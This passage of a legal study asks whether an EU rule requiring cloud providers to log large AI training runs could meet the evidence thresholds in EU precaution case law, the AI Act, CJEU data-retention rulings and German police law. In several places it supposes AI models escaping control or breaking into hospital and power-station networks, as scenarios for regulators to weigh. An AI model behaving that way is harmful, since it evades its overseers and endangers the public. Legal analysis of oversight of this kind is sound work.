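Pfizer then argued that it had lost its investment and its income from the product, and that many people had lost their jobs, after some thirty years in which the authorities had repeatedly checked that virginiamycin was safe. Spanish pig and cattle farmers put their own losses at about 30 million euros. The court held that protecting health can justify serious economic harm to particular companies and must take precedence over economic considerations. It also gave reasons specific to the case. Farmers could raise animals without antibiotics, and another authorised growth promoter remained for nearly every species. The ban was provisional, the Commission had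 to review it by the end of 2000, and most countries had a six-month transition period.

Pfizer also complained that the Council had not done a cost-benefit analysis. The court found such analysis in the Dutch and Swedish reports before the Council. It would have intervened only if the Council had made a manifest error in weighing them. In *Alpharma*, the judges described cost-benefit analysis as one expression of proportionality in cases involving risk, and the Council accepted that it had to carry one out.

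### From the communication of 2000 to *Bayer*

In February 2000, while the case was pending, the Commission published a communication on how it would use the precautionary principle. Officials were to begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. Any measure was to be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with similar measures. Officials were also to examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and to revisit the measure as the science developed. The judges largely reaffirmed these principles, according to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

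The communication is more than advice, because EU judges check whether an institution has followed its own published guidelines. In 2018, after a challenge by the chemical company BASF, the General Court annulled restrictions on the insecticide fipronil because the Commission had not examined the costs and benefits as the communication required.

Two months after *Pfizer*, the drug companies in *Artegodan* won their case against a Commission decision withdrawing several appetite suppressants. The judges found that the Commission had no power to make the decision. They also found that it had no new data on the drugs, since experts had only changed their standard for judging long-term effectiveness. An authority needs solid evidence that raises reasonable doubt about a product, but the evidence need not be conclusive. In 2003 the higher court upheld the result solely because the Commission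 lacked the power to act. According to an interim order on withdrawn medicines, available on BAILII, health takes precedence over economic considerations, but a mere reference to public health does not excuse a judge from examining the circumstances.

Producers have mostly lost since then. In *Gowan* (2010), the CJEU upheld tight limits on the fungicide fenarimol, which officials suspected of disrupting hormones. The court required the authority to identify the possible harm and then assess the risk comprehensively using the most reliable data. If the studies are insufficient or inconclusive, but real harm is likely should the risk materialise, the authority may impose restrictions that are objective and non-discriminatory. The same year, in *Afton Chemical*, the court applied this reasoning to a European Parliament and Council law limiting a manganese additive in petrol. In *Bayer* (2021),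 it upheld restrictions on insecticides that may harm bees and confirmed that the Commission did not have to wait for an exhaustive risk assessment.

In *Blaise* (2019), by contrast, French activists on trial for damaging containers of weedkiller argued that the EU's pesticide regulation was too weak to satisfy the precautionary principle. The CJEU found nothing to invalidate the regulation, a ruling that *Fact or Fiction* examines in detail. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* examines how far people can use the principle to challenge measures that protect too little. It argues that the court follows a quantitative threshold approach in challenges to regulatory acts, which is legally tenable but cannot do justice to the principle's true nature. People who want the EU to do more about AI would therefore struggle to use the principle in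 court, much like the claimants in the collider cases.

### Whether the evidence test is too weak

A sceptic could argue that authorities hardly ever fail this test. The Council acted against its committee's advice on virginiamycin and without the committee's advice on bacitracin zinc, and won both times. The court required independent, published advice about the rat study but made an exception after finding that there was none. Judges who look only for manifest errors will rarely find one in a precaution case, because scientists nearly always disagree in such cases. On this view, the rule against hypothetical risk excludes only claims that no scientist supports.

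Segnana acknowledges the court's "leniency" but defends the approach. He argues that when nobody knows whether a risk is real, political bodies, rather than scientists or judges, should decide whether society should accept it. The duty to obtain and answer expert advice still protects companies against arbitrary decisions, because it gives judges something to check.

The defence is partly right, since *Artegodan* and the fipronil case show that authorities lose when they have no new data or skip a required analysis. But procedure protects a company only if the authority cannot easily find experts who share its view. On antibiotics, the Council could point to the World Health Organization and to what the court called the great majority of scientists. Experts on AI catastrophe are far more divided, so a determined authority and a determined company could each assemble a respectable panel. The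 company's main protection would then be the rule on departing from advice, provided the authority had to consult a standing committee that it had not picked for the occasion.

### The thresholds in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act provides for such a committee, a scientific panel of independent experts. Articles 90 to 93, which have applied since August 2026, also set out how much evidence the Commission needs for each step against a general-purpose AI model (one that people can use for many tasks).

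| Article | Step | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | The panel sends the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk |
| 91 | The Commission requests documents and information | A need to assess whether the developer complies |
| 92 | The AI Office evaluates the model itself | Insufficient information on compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate, in particular after an alert |
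| 93 | The Commission requests risk-reducing measures | An evaluation that has led to a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk |

More intrusive measures require stronger evidence, roughly in line with Alexy's second law of balancing. The panel can issue an alert on suspicion, but it must give its reasons and describe the facts, and the risk must be concrete. A general warning that advanced AI might one day escape control would not qualify. A "substantiated" concern requires more than suspicion but, like the risk in *Pfizer*, does not have to be proven. The Act is stricter in one respect, because the concern must come from an evaluation of the particular model. The Commission could not rely on results from a similar model, as the Council did in *Alpharma*, although such results might justify starting an evaluation.

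Article 93 also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The provision does not repeat the requirement of a serious and substantiated concern for these heavier steps, and requires only that they be necessary and appropriate. It would be strange if a recall needed less evidence than a safety fix, and a court would probably use proportionality and the *Pfizer* requirements to demand at least as much. The powers are too new for EU judges to have ruled on this.

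The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary text that developers can sign to show how they comply with the Act. In a recital to its safety and security chapter, signatories recognise the role of the precautionary principle for systemic risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the available data. They also accept that developers should consider current trends in research and adoption when identifying such risks. This encourages extrapolation, which *Pfizer* neither requires nor rules out. A trend in measured test results is scientific data of a kind, but a forecast that extends the trend to an ability no model has shown is closer to conjecture, and its support weakens the further it reaches.

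### The logging duty under the *Pfizer* test

The AI Act does not oblige cloud providers to log their customers' training runs, so the example logging duty would need new legislation. That legislation would be vulnerable if it rested on warning evidence alone. Surveys record what researchers believe and scenarios describe what could happen, but neither tests whether the harm can occur. For biological weapons, the authority would have data on how pathogens spread and kill, but not on whether a model lets a novice do something he could not do without it. It would have even less data on loss of control. The authority could argue that a log needs less evidence than a ban because it restricts people far less, and the staged thresholds in the AI Act give that argument some weight. But *Pfizer* bars measures based on pure conjecture and makes no exception for light ones.

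Test evidence would change the result. The rat study showed that a harmful process could occur under controlled conditions, although no Danish patient had yet suffered from it. A controlled evaluation in which a model helps novices with the hard parts of making a pathogen would be similar evidence. Some experts would say that it proves little about the real world, as the scientific committee said of the rat study in 1998, but the authority could overrule them if its reasons were of similar quality to theirs.

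Secrecy would be a bigger problem. The authority may not want to publish how a model helped someone make a weapon, and many of the relevant tests belong to the companies that built the models. Unpublished tests by interested parties resemble the analysis that the court refused to accept as scientific advice. A summary by independent experts who had seen the full results might be a compromise, but judges would have to accept less transparency than *Pfizer* requires.

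Evidence of an incident would add less here than in Alexy's formula, where each level of evidence adds weight to the authority's side. The Council won without any recorded case of harm in Denmark, and the court said expressly that authorities need not wait for one. An incident would mainly help with proportionality, because it would weaken the argument for waiting and might show whether a log would have given officials useful notice.

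At the necessity step, opponents would point out that the AI Act already requires developers to notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold for systemic risk, presumed to be 10²⁵ operations of training compute. They would have to show that notification works as well as a log kept by cloud providers, which would be difficult because the log is meant to find developers who do not notify the Commission. The legislature could strengthen its position by copying features that helped the Council, such as a review date and a transition period.

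These arguments apply well to the cloud providers, whose losses are economic, like Pfizer's, and much smaller, but not to their customers. The court ranked health above economic considerations, but a customer who objects to an authority recording its activities without suspicion may rely on privacy or the protection of personal data. EU judges review interference with those rights much more closely than they reviewed the ban on a feed additive.

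## Serious threats to national security in EU data retention law

Phone and internet companies can see whom their customers contact, when and from where. European governments have long wanted them to store this information about everyone, in case the police or intelligence services need it later. The resulting cases are the closest in EU law to the example logging duty, because both involve ordering private companies to record what all their customers do. In them, the CJEU has worked out when a state may give such an order without suspecting anyone in particular.

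An EU directive from 2002 makes traffic data (such as the date, length and recipient of a call) and location data confidential. Member states may make exceptions for purposes such as national security and criminal investigations, if the exceptions are necessary and proportionate. In 2006 the EU required companies to store the data, but the CJEU struck that law down in 2014 for violating fundamental rights. Several countries kept similar laws of their own, and people continued to challenge them.

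### What each purpose can justify

*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies store data about all their users. The CJEU had previously considered such storage only as a way of fighting crime, and now had to decide whether national security could justify more storage. It ranked the possible purposes by importance, so that a more serious intrusion needs a more important purpose.

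| What companies must keep | What can justify it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic and location data on all users | A serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" | Fixed period, binding review by a court or independent body |
| Traffic and location data on selected people or places | Serious crime, serious threats to public security, national security | Objective selection criteria, fixed period |
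| Data the company already holds, under a "quick freeze" order | Serious crime, national security | Judicial review, fixed period |
| The IP address (internet connection number) behind every connection | Serious crime, serious threats to public security, national security | Strictly necessary period, strict rules on use |
| Names and contact details of all users | Any crime, public security, national security | No fixed period needed |

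The court defined national security as the interest in protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's "fundamental constitutional, political, economic or social structures", particularly those that directly threaten society, the population or the state itself, such as terrorism.

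Normally a state must show an objective connection between the data it wants stored and its purpose in storing them. General storage fails this requirement when the purpose is fighting crime, because it covers people without even a remote link to any offence. For national security, the court held that the threat itself can establish the connection, so the state does not have to show that any particular user is dangerous.

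The state must have "sufficiently solid grounds" for believing it faces such a threat. Each storage order must end after a foreseeable period. The state may renew the order if the threat persists, but storage "cannot be systematic in nature".

### Concrete threats and permanent risks

Governments soon asked for more latitude to retain data. In *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána*, a man convicted of murder in Ireland challenged the law under which phone companies had stored data that the police used against him. At the hearing, the European Commission suggested treating particularly serious crime like a threat to national security. The CJEU (2022) refused because this would create an intermediate category between national security and ordinary public security.

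The court based the difference on how concrete the danger is. Serious crime is a "general and permanent risk" in any society. A threat to national security must be genuine and present, or at least foreseeable, so general storage for a limited time can be justified only if "sufficiently concrete circumstances have arisen". The threat may therefore lie in the future, but the facts that make it foreseeable must already exist.

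The CJEU's test combines severity and probability differently from the German order on the particle collider, which lets the state act at a lower probability when the harm would be greater. The CJEU allows general storage only if the threat is severe enough. The state must then also point to concrete circumstances, and nothing in the court's wording lets it offer fewer of them when the disaster would be larger.

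In *SpaceNet* (2022), the CJEU also ruled against general retention with shorter storage periods. Two companies had challenged a German law that, according to DW's *ECJ rules against mass data retention in Germany*, required phone and internet data to be available for four or ten weeks. The law's purposes included preventing specific risks to national security as well as prosecuting serious crime, as SCL's *Court of Justice confirms EU law prevents general and indiscriminate retention* (2022) notes. The law firm Wiggin notes that the court treated storing data and reading them as separate intrusions, so strict rules on who may read the data cannot make up for storing too much. An authority defending a log of AI training therefore could not rely only on a promise that few officials would see it.

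The same phrase appears in a case about air travel. EU law requires airlines to send passengers' booking records to the police, and in June 2022 the CJEU limited this system. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, explains in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* that states may collect records from all flights within the EU only when they face a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat, and must otherwise select particular flights. Agence Europe's *Application of PNR directive to intra-EU flights* reported that several national delegations saw significant disadvantages in selecting flights and that the Council presidency wanted to explore alternatives.

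But the court let states go on collecting records from all flights into and out of the EU even when they faced no such threat. Supporters of the logging duty can therefore argue that EU law allows a permanent, suspicionless record of an activity closely enough connected to the danger. Opponents can answer that police had long experience of terrorists and traffickers crossing borders by air, whereas nobody has comparable experience of disasters caused by training runs.

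### How France proved a threat

The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, had referred some of the questions in *La Quadrature du Net* to the EU Court of Justice. In April 2021 it had to apply the answers and decide whether France faced a serious threat to national security. The court announced in its press release, *Connection data* (2021), that the existing threat justified general storage of data.

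The Conseil d'État relied mostly on evidence of recent violence. It cited six terrorist attacks carried out in France in 2020, which killed seven people and injured eleven, and two more that the authorities foiled in early 2021. The government had kept the national terrorism alert at one of its higher levels since October 2020. The judges also mentioned espionage, foreign interference, sabotage and industrial spying against French companies, and growing activity by radical and extremist groups. They concluded that the threat was present as well as foreseeable.

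The judges assessed the threat to national security against a broad list of national interests in French law, including major economic, industrial and scientific interests and preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Storing data for one year seemed acceptable to them. But French law did not require the government to check regularly whether the threat persisted, so the judges gave the government six months to add a review at least once a year.

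The French judges were less receptive to the CJEU's milder alternative, selective storage. Telecommunications companies told them that their networks could not sort data by geographical area or category of person. The judges added that nobody can know in advance who will commit a crime or where, so selective storage would miss first-time offenders. They therefore let criminal investigators use quick freeze orders to obtain data that companies were storing for national security. This is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's 2020 statement that officials may in principle use stored data only for the purpose that justified storing them.

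La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group that gave the Luxembourg case its name, thought the French ruling entirely disregarded the CJEU's principles, according to Telecompaper's *French supreme court backs retention of telecom data on national security grounds* (2021). Rojszczak, in *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data*, also criticises the French court for distorting the CJEU's position. The criticism seems fair on the use of data in criminal cases. The court had better grounds for its view of the threat itself, since it could cite the dates of attacks and the number of victims. But a threat that stays high for years starts to resemble the permanent risk that the CJEU later excluded, and an annual review may do little more than confirm it.

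An AI authority could find some support in the French judges' decision to add up several dangers, including some that would not destabilise a country on their own. The decision is less useful on what makes a threat foreseeable before anyone has carried out an attack, because France had already suffered attacks and the judges did not have to answer that question.

### Watertight storage and the rulings still to come

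Until 2024, the CJEU treated storing everyone's IP addresses as a serious intrusion, because investigators could use them to reconstruct a person's online activity. The court relaxed this position in a second case called *La Quadrature du Net*, about a French agency that pursues illegal file sharing. Under that ruling, storing IP addresses need not be a serious intrusion if the law keeps them strictly separate from other data, so that nobody can combine them into a detailed picture of someone's private life. Investigating ordinary offences can then justify the storage.

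In September 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the CJEU, proposed extending this reasoning in *Académie Fiscale*, a case about a 2022 Belgian law. According to the CJEU press release *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he would allow general storage of traffic and location data if it were strictly necessary and a "genuinely watertight separation" stopped anyone from combining the different categories throughout the storage period. He thinks the Belgian law fails because it has no such separation and sometimes lets companies decide what to keep and for how long. Mondaq's *AG Opinion Flags New Data Retention Compliance Risks For Irish Telecoms* notes that Ireland's newer law does not expressly require such a separation either.

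His opinion does not bind the judges, who had only begun their deliberations when he gave it. If they follow him, states could order general storage for purposes other than countering a serious threat to national security, and governments would have less need to prove that such a threat exists. Disputes would then turn to the technical question of whether the separation works, which a court would have to decide.

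EU governments have also been preparing new legislation. *Uchovávání dat o síťovém provozu v EU opět na scéně*, a report from the Czech technology site Root.cz, describes a plan that a Council working group discussed in September 2025. It would extend storage duties to hosting companies and file-sharing services, including cloud storage, and most states wanted data kept for at least one year. The Commission and the member states aimed to present a final version in the first half of 2026. The plan is about identifying people in criminal investigations, not computing power, but a general duty on cloud companies to keep customer records would make the logging duty look less unusual.

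### Whether an AI catastrophe is a threat to national security

An AI catastrophe would be serious enough to meet the CJEU's definition. An epidemic that killed millions would directly threaten the population, and a cyberattack that cut off a country's electricity for weeks could destabilise its economy and its government. The court gives terrorism only as an example, and France already treats the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a national security matter in its list of interests.

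The definition refers to activities, which fits some AI harms better than others. A group that uses a model to make a pathogen is close to the court's example. A developer who loses control of a model intends no harm, and a judge might see that as an industrial accident, which falls under public safety. The government's best answer is that the definition depends on what an activity could do, so training a model would qualify, whatever the developer intended, if the government showed that the model could escape.

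Foreseeability is harder to establish. A danger that grows with general progress in AI and is not tied to a particular date, place or group looks much like a general and permanent risk. Supporters of monitoring can reply that crime is permanent, whereas a dangerous AI ability first appears in a particular model at a particular time. This is a good reply once such a model exists. Before then, the government can only forecast the concrete circumstances that the CJEU requires to exist already.

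The log must also help against the threat the government has proved. Misuse by terrorists fits the definition best and is the easiest AI harm to describe concretely, but a log of training runs would not reveal a terrorist who uses somebody else's model. The log is more useful against loss of control, because it shows who is building the most powerful new models, but concrete circumstances are hardest to name for that danger. A government might therefore prove a threat of terrorist misuse and then defend the log as a response to loss of control, which a careful judge should not allow.

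Time limits create another difficulty, because a log must run continuously to give early warning, while the CJEU allows general storage only as an exception. The government can meet both requirements by renewing the order each year on fresh evidence. Each year brings new AI models and test results, so this review could be more than a formality. But if the government cited the same expert surveys every year, the system would in effect be permanent.

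Under the EU treaty, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, so the EU could hardly use a regulation creating the logging duty to declare a national security threat on behalf of all 27 countries. It might instead set common rules and let each government activate them, but developers could then rent computers in a country that had not done so.

### The logging duty under the CJEU's test

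The judgments concern people's phone and internet use, and the directive behind most of them does not cover companies that merely host data. The Conseil d'État found that the EU's general data protection regulation covers hosting companies instead, but that the conditions for general storage are the same. The legal news site JD Supra also reports that obligations on cloud providers must follow the CJEU's principles. But the regulation protects individuals, and most customers who train very large models are companies. A researcher whose own name is in the log could rely on the judgments directly, but a company would have a weaker claim to the same protection.

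The log's content also makes the intrusion milder. It contains more than names and contact details, but it does not reveal anyone's friends, movements or reading, which traffic and location data can. A court could reasonably find that the log is not a serious intrusion, particularly if the authority keeps it apart from other records, as the 2024 judgment encourages. The government would then not need to prove a threat to national security. Preventing crime or protecting public security could be enough, provided the log served that purpose.

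Customers can reasonably counter that a cloud provider must check everyone's use to find the training runs above the threshold. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the CJEU considered French software that searched all users' data for signs of terrorism. It held that such screening counts as general processing of everyone's data, even if it initially identifies nobody, and called the intrusion particularly serious. The ruling supports customers less than it first appears to, because the French software could reveal what people read online, while cloud providers already measure compute for billing. But it would support them much more if officials tried to catch developers who split a large run among several accounts, because providers would then have to compare customers' identities, payments and working patterns.

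The government could also present the duty as selective storage, since it covers only customers above a set size. In the Irish case, the CJEU allowed states to select airports, stations and other strategic places, or areas with a high average crime rate, without specific signs that anyone there was planning a crime. A compute threshold is objective in the same way. But the places have to be at high risk of serious crime or particularly vulnerable to it, so the government would need some evidence that the same is true of large training runs.

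If a court nevertheless treated the log as equivalent to general storage of communications data, the result would depend heavily on the level of evidence. With warning evidence alone, the duty would very probably fail. Surveys and scenarios may convince a judge that the danger deserves study, but the risk they describe could occur at any time or never, which is close to what the CJEU means by a permanent risk. The requirement of concrete circumstances is stricter than the ban on hypothetical risk in *Pfizer*, because even good scientific data about a danger might not satisfy it.

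Test evidence would make the government's case arguable. If independent evaluators found that a model already on sale could guide a novice through the hardest steps of making a pathogen, and intelligence services knew of groups looking for such help, the government could name the model, the ability and the people who might use it. Without a known group, the case would be weaker, because the test would show that the model has the ability but not that anyone is about to use it. Either way, the customers could argue that the danger comes from one existing model and that the authority should deal with its developer instead of logging everyone. The government would have to show that other developers were likely to reach the same ability soon, and that a log would identify them in time.

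Evidence of an incident could satisfy the test, as the attacks did in France, if the incident was grave enough or part of a pattern. A model that broke into one company's computers would not threaten the structures of a country, but a court might find that several intrusions into hospitals and power stations did, especially if it was as willing to combine threats as the Conseil d'État. Even then, the order should last no longer than the evidence supports, and the government would have to show at each renewal that the danger remained.

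## German danger thresholds for preventive surveillance

The CJEU distinguishes foreseeable threats from permanent risks. German police law uses a finer scale of dangers, and the police gain stronger powers at higher levels. The Federal Constitutional Court has used this scale to decide how early the state may watch people who have done nothing wrong. The example logging duty would also watch such people.

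The police normally need a concrete danger before they may act. *Was darf Bayerns Polizei?*, Kirsch's explainer for the German broadcaster ZDF, gives the example of two people who agree in a chat group to rob a petrol station at a set time. Three thresholds are lower than concrete danger and one is higher.

| Step | What officials must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General threat situation | Harm of some kind is possible | Terrorism after 11 September 2001 |
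| Abstract danger | Situations of a certain type are likely enough to cause harm | Dogs that have bitten people running loose |
| Impending danger | Facts point to a type of attack and the people involved, or one person's conduct makes an attack likely | Somebody behaves strangely around an arms factory |
| Concrete danger | Harm is sufficiently likely in this case, in the foreseeable future | The robbery planned in the chat group |
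| Immediate danger | Harm has begun, or will almost certainly begin very soon | The robbers walk in with a gun |

The court's English translations call a concrete danger "specific" and an immediate one "present".

Abstract danger differs from the other thresholds because it concerns types of situation and so justifies general rules. It requires no less probability than a concrete danger. In 2002 the Federal Administrative Court struck down breed-based rules in a Lower Saxony dog ordinance because experts disagreed about whether breed alone made a dog dangerous. The court held that a ministry could not regulate on a mere suspicion of danger and that parliament had to decide whether to take precautions that early.

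### Graver harm, lower probability

German courts vary the probability of harm that officials must show. Under the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006), the graver the possible harm and the lighter the intrusion, the less probable the harm has to be and the less certain the facts behind the suspicion need to be. The measure's chance of success also counts, so a search that will probably find nothing needs a stronger case.

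However important the threatened interest, officials must still show a sufficient probability of harm, and a serious intrusion must rest on specific facts. If a man has bought detonators, the police may search his flat sooner if they suspect a large bomb than if they suspect a small one. But they may not search every flat in the city merely because somebody might be building a bomb, however large. Expected-value calculations have no such limit. Alexy's formula does set a limit, but by capping the weight given to the harm instead of requiring specific facts.

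### The search for sleepers

The 2006 order arose from the search for terrorists after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some of the attackers had lived in Germany, and police forces across the country began looking for "sleepers", terrorists who live inconspicuously until they attack. The police used dragnet screening (*Rasterfahndung*), in which a computer compares records from many public and private bodies with a profile.

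In October 2001 a Düsseldorf court ordered universities, residents' registration offices and the Central Register of Foreigners to hand over data on men born between 1960 and 1983. The police in North Rhine-Westphalia received about 5.2 million records. They searched them for current or former students aged 18 to 40, of Muslim faith and from listed countries, and found 11,004 matches. Nationwide the police collected almost 32,000 such records and compared them with other lists, such as holders of pilot's licences. By the time of the ruling the screening had identified no sleepers.

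A Moroccan student at Duisburg University challenged the order. The state's police act required an immediate danger, and the lower courts had held that the mere possibility of another attack was enough because the damage could be so great. The Federal Constitutional Court disagreed by six votes to two. It held that neither the general threat since the attacks nor tension in foreign policy justified the screening without further facts, for example that somebody was preparing an attack.

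The judges considered the intrusion serious because it covered people's religion, allowed the police to combine data sets and could stigmatise Muslims. It also reached millions of people who had given no cause for it. Sleepers are by definition inconspicuous, so the police could not look for suspicious behaviour and had to search by very general traits. The judges added that the police cannot determine from a general threat which data they need, so a power based on such a threat would have practically no limits.

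The court held that a concrete danger is enough. It need not be immediate, because screening takes so long that starting only then would usually be too late. The danger may also be permanent, meaning that harm could occur at any time over a long period. This differs from the "permanent risk" of crime that the CJEU found insufficient, because the German court requires compelling and specific facts showing that the harm is sufficiently likely.

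Justice Haas dissented because she thought the great damage a terrorist attack could do justified requiring a lower probability, and she considered the intrusion minor. She considered it minor because the state already held the data, and people stayed anonymous in practice until the police had narrowed the list to fewer than a hundred. In her view, an intrusion does not become worse for one person because it also affects others. Her view that the intrusion was minor is hard to accept for a search by religion and origin, but it would fit a log of AI training runs much better.

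### Two routes to earlier surveillance

In 2008 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a North Rhine-Westphalian law that let the region's domestic intelligence service secretly search computers over the internet. Because a computer can hold a record of somebody's whole life, the court allowed such searches only if facts indicated a danger to an exceptionally important interest, such as life or the existence of the state. It did not require the danger to be fully concrete.

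The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) built on this when it reviewed the counter-terrorism powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office. It allowed surveillance before a concrete danger exists in two situations. In the first, the facts must show what type of incident might occur, that it will occur within a foreseeable time, and who is involved, at least precisely enough for the police to aim the surveillance at them. The second, which the court developed for terrorism, can apply even if the police know neither the type of attack nor its timing. It requires that a person's own conduct create a specific probability that he will commit terrorist acts in the not too distant future. The standard example is someone returning from a terrorist training camp abroad.

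The court held one of the Office's powers unconstitutional because it did not require predictions of terrorist offences to be "based on facts, rather than merely on general experience". It also rejected a power to tap the phones of people thought to be preparing terrorist crimes, because the conditions for using it were too vague. But it upheld the power to search computers remotely after reading the two routes into the statute.

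Both routes allow surveillance when the police do not yet know the place, the method or even the kind of attack, provided they know enough about the person. An authority worried about AI, by contrast, can usually describe the disaster in some detail but not say who would cause it.

### Data the police already hold

The court then applied these thresholds to the analysis of stored data. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2020) held that officials trying to prevent attacks may mine the counter-terrorism database shared by the police and intelligence services only if there is at least an impending danger. In 2023 it ruled on laws from Hesse and Hamburg that let the police link their own databases and search them automatically. Hesse was already doing so with software from the American company Palantir. The court found both laws unconstitutional because they set no adequate threshold for using a tool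 that could produce detailed new information about people.

The 2023 judgment also allowed legislatures to set a lower threshold. Far-reaching analysis requires at least an impending danger to a particularly weighty interest, but if the statute narrowly limits the data and methods, the intrusion is lighter and the police may use the tool earlier. *KI für alle* (Jennissen 2026), an article in a civil liberties journal, describes a wave of federal and state police laws that provide for complex automated analysis, matching faces and other biometric data against the internet, live biometric identification, and software that monitors behaviour in public places.

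The Federal Constitutional Court's second judgment on the Federal Criminal Police Office, *Judgment of 1 October 2024* (2024), dealt with data storage. The Office could use a national police platform to keep identifying data about people charged with crimes, in case the data became useful later. The court held that such storage requires a forecast, based on facts, that the people concerned are sufficiently likely to have a connection with possible future crimes and that the particular data can help prevent or prosecute those crimes. The statute must also limit how long the police keep the data, because a forecast loses force over time unless new circumstances support it. The court gave the legislature until the end of July 2025 to enact new rules.

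The judgment also allows the police to use intrusive covert methods against a suspect's contact only if they could lawfully use comparable methods against the suspect.

If the police kept the log, they would find it very hard to meet the storage requirements, because a cloud customer who buys a lot of compute to train a large model has not attracted even the suspicion that a person charged with a crime has.

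### Bavaria's general power

The Federal Constitutional Court developed the concept of impending danger to limit particular surveillance powers. In 2017 Bavaria made it a condition for police action in general. According to taz's *Ausweitung der Polizeibefugnisse*, the state government pointed to the terrorist attack on a Berlin Christmas market and a racist shooting at a Munich shopping centre. The government extended police powers further in 2018, and 30,000 people protested in Munich.

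The current version, Article 11a of the state's police act, dates from 2021. It lets officers take the measures they need to clarify the facts and stop a danger from arising if either a person's conduct or preparatory acts suggest that serious attacks will follow within a foreseeable time. The attacks must threaten an important interest, such as life, the security of the state or critical infrastructure.

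*Abstrakte Gefahr als Eingriffsvoraussetzung* (Heidebach, 2017) criticised the original bill for abandoning the principle that an intrusion on rights normally requires a concrete danger. Other critics say the act gives the police surveillance powers that belong to the intelligence services. *Darf die Polizei zu viel* (Melcher, Krefting and Mersi) reported that the German Federal Bar called Article 11a badly worded and too vague.

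Bavaria's own constitutional court largely upheld the article in March 2025. The press release, the Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Generalklausel des Art. 11 a Polizeiaufgabengesetz* (2025), explains that the article is constitutional only if the police and the courts read it narrowly:

- If the police rely on a person's conduct alone, they must expect a terrorist attack or something comparable.
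- They may use the article for the gravest intrusions at most during a transitional period, when a new kind of threat has appeared that the legislature has not yet considered.
- They may not use it to intrude deeply on people's control over their personal data.

The court also found that the article does not authorize secret measures or burdens on uninvolved third parties. Officers cannot use it to avoid the judicial approval that other provisions require.

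These limits answer much of the criticism, but officers must still apply a statute whose wording is misleading. The Federal Constitutional Court held its own hearing in July 2026. Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, argued that the police cannot wait until they know every detail of a possible attack. Markus Möstl, the law professor representing the state, said officers mostly use the power for mild steps, such as checking someone's identity or telling them to leave. Typical cases involve aggressive former partners, or men who conspicuously watch nursery children. Thorsten Kingreen, for the challengers, conceded that Bavaria had not become a police state but worried about what a future government might do with the power. Janisch, in *Bayerns Polizeigesetz steht auf der Kippe*, thought the federal judges were sceptical, and WNOZ's *Bayerisches Polizeigesetz in Karlsruhe auf Prüfstand*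 reported that a judgment would take some months.

An authority confronted with a dangerous AI model might invoke the exception for new threats, but it would still need facts pointing to an attack, and the exception would end once the legislature had had time to act. The article could not support the logging duty, because cloud providers are third parties and most of their customers have given no cause for suspicion.

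### A danger without a culprit

Deliberate misuse of AI fits the German scale fairly well. With only warning evidence, the police know that somebody might one day use a model to make a weapon, which is a general threat situation like the one in 2001. Test evidence suggests that a model is dangerous without identifying anyone who might misuse it. If the police then learn that someone has been asking that model about pathogens and buying laboratory equipment, they may well have an impending danger. That would justify watching him, but it would hardly justify logging other people's training runs.

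Both routes to early surveillance fit loss of control much less well, because they require someone who is planning an attack or likely to commit one. A developer whose model later escapes has not planned an attack. A court could apply either route only if it treated the model as a person or the developer's ordinary work as preparation for an attack, and neither seems likely.

The older category of concrete danger is more useful here because it does not require bad intentions. German police can act against the owner of a leaking oil tank whether or not he is to blame for the leak. An authority could treat a company that runs a dangerous AI model the same way if facts showed that the model was likely to cause serious harm in the foreseeable future. However, the relaxed thresholds that allow police to act before a danger is concrete were made for terrorists.

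Test evidence could establish a concrete danger in some cases. A controlled test shows only what a model can do, so the authority would also need facts about how the company uses it, such as that the model has internet access and its safeguards have failed repeatedly. Test results for many models of one type might show an abstract danger and support general safety rules. Surveys and scenarios probably would not show an abstract danger, since the dog case suggests that a dispute among experts leaves only a suspicion.

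An AI system that is breaking into a hospital's network is an immediate danger. Once the attack is over, it is evidence of further danger only if its cause remains, for example because the company still runs the same model without a fix. A series of incidents involving models from several developers could amount to a permanent danger in the sense of the 2006 order. Such a series is probably the closest the logging duty could come to meeting a police-law threshold.

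### Duties on firms below the threshold

Parliament could avoid most of this difficulty by making the log part of business regulation. The danger thresholds restrict intrusive powers against people, whereas a general duty on companies must be proportionate but does not require a concrete danger. German nuclear law already requires operators to take precautions against harm that is only theoretically possible. The dog case also suggests that parliament is the body that may act on a suspicion.

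The 2006 order does not rule out such a duty. The court required a concrete danger partly because the legislature had not designed the screening to spare the people affected any notable impairment. The example log contains nothing about religion or origin. Customers would know about it, and few of them train models large enough to appear in it. Most are companies, which have a weaker claim to data protection. A German court might therefore accept the duty based on well-examined warning evidence, although it would still count the lack of suspicion against the duty.

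The thresholds apply again when officials want to use the log against somebody. In its 2010 data retention judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that telecommunications companies could in principle store everybody's connection data for six months. But it let the police use the data to prevent harm only if facts showed a concrete danger to an important interest, such as life. The court considered it important that many private companies, rather than the state, held the data.

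The example duty is weaker on this point because providers send every record to a public authority. Customers could propose that providers report only the number and size of training runs, and disclose names only when the authority has facts about a danger. The authority would then notice a surge in large runs but would not know whom to ask. It could reasonably object that the purpose of the log is to let it talk to developers before there is a danger. A court might accept that objection if the authority were a technical regulator that used the names to arrange safety tests, and if the statute barred it from passing the names to the police without a concrete danger.

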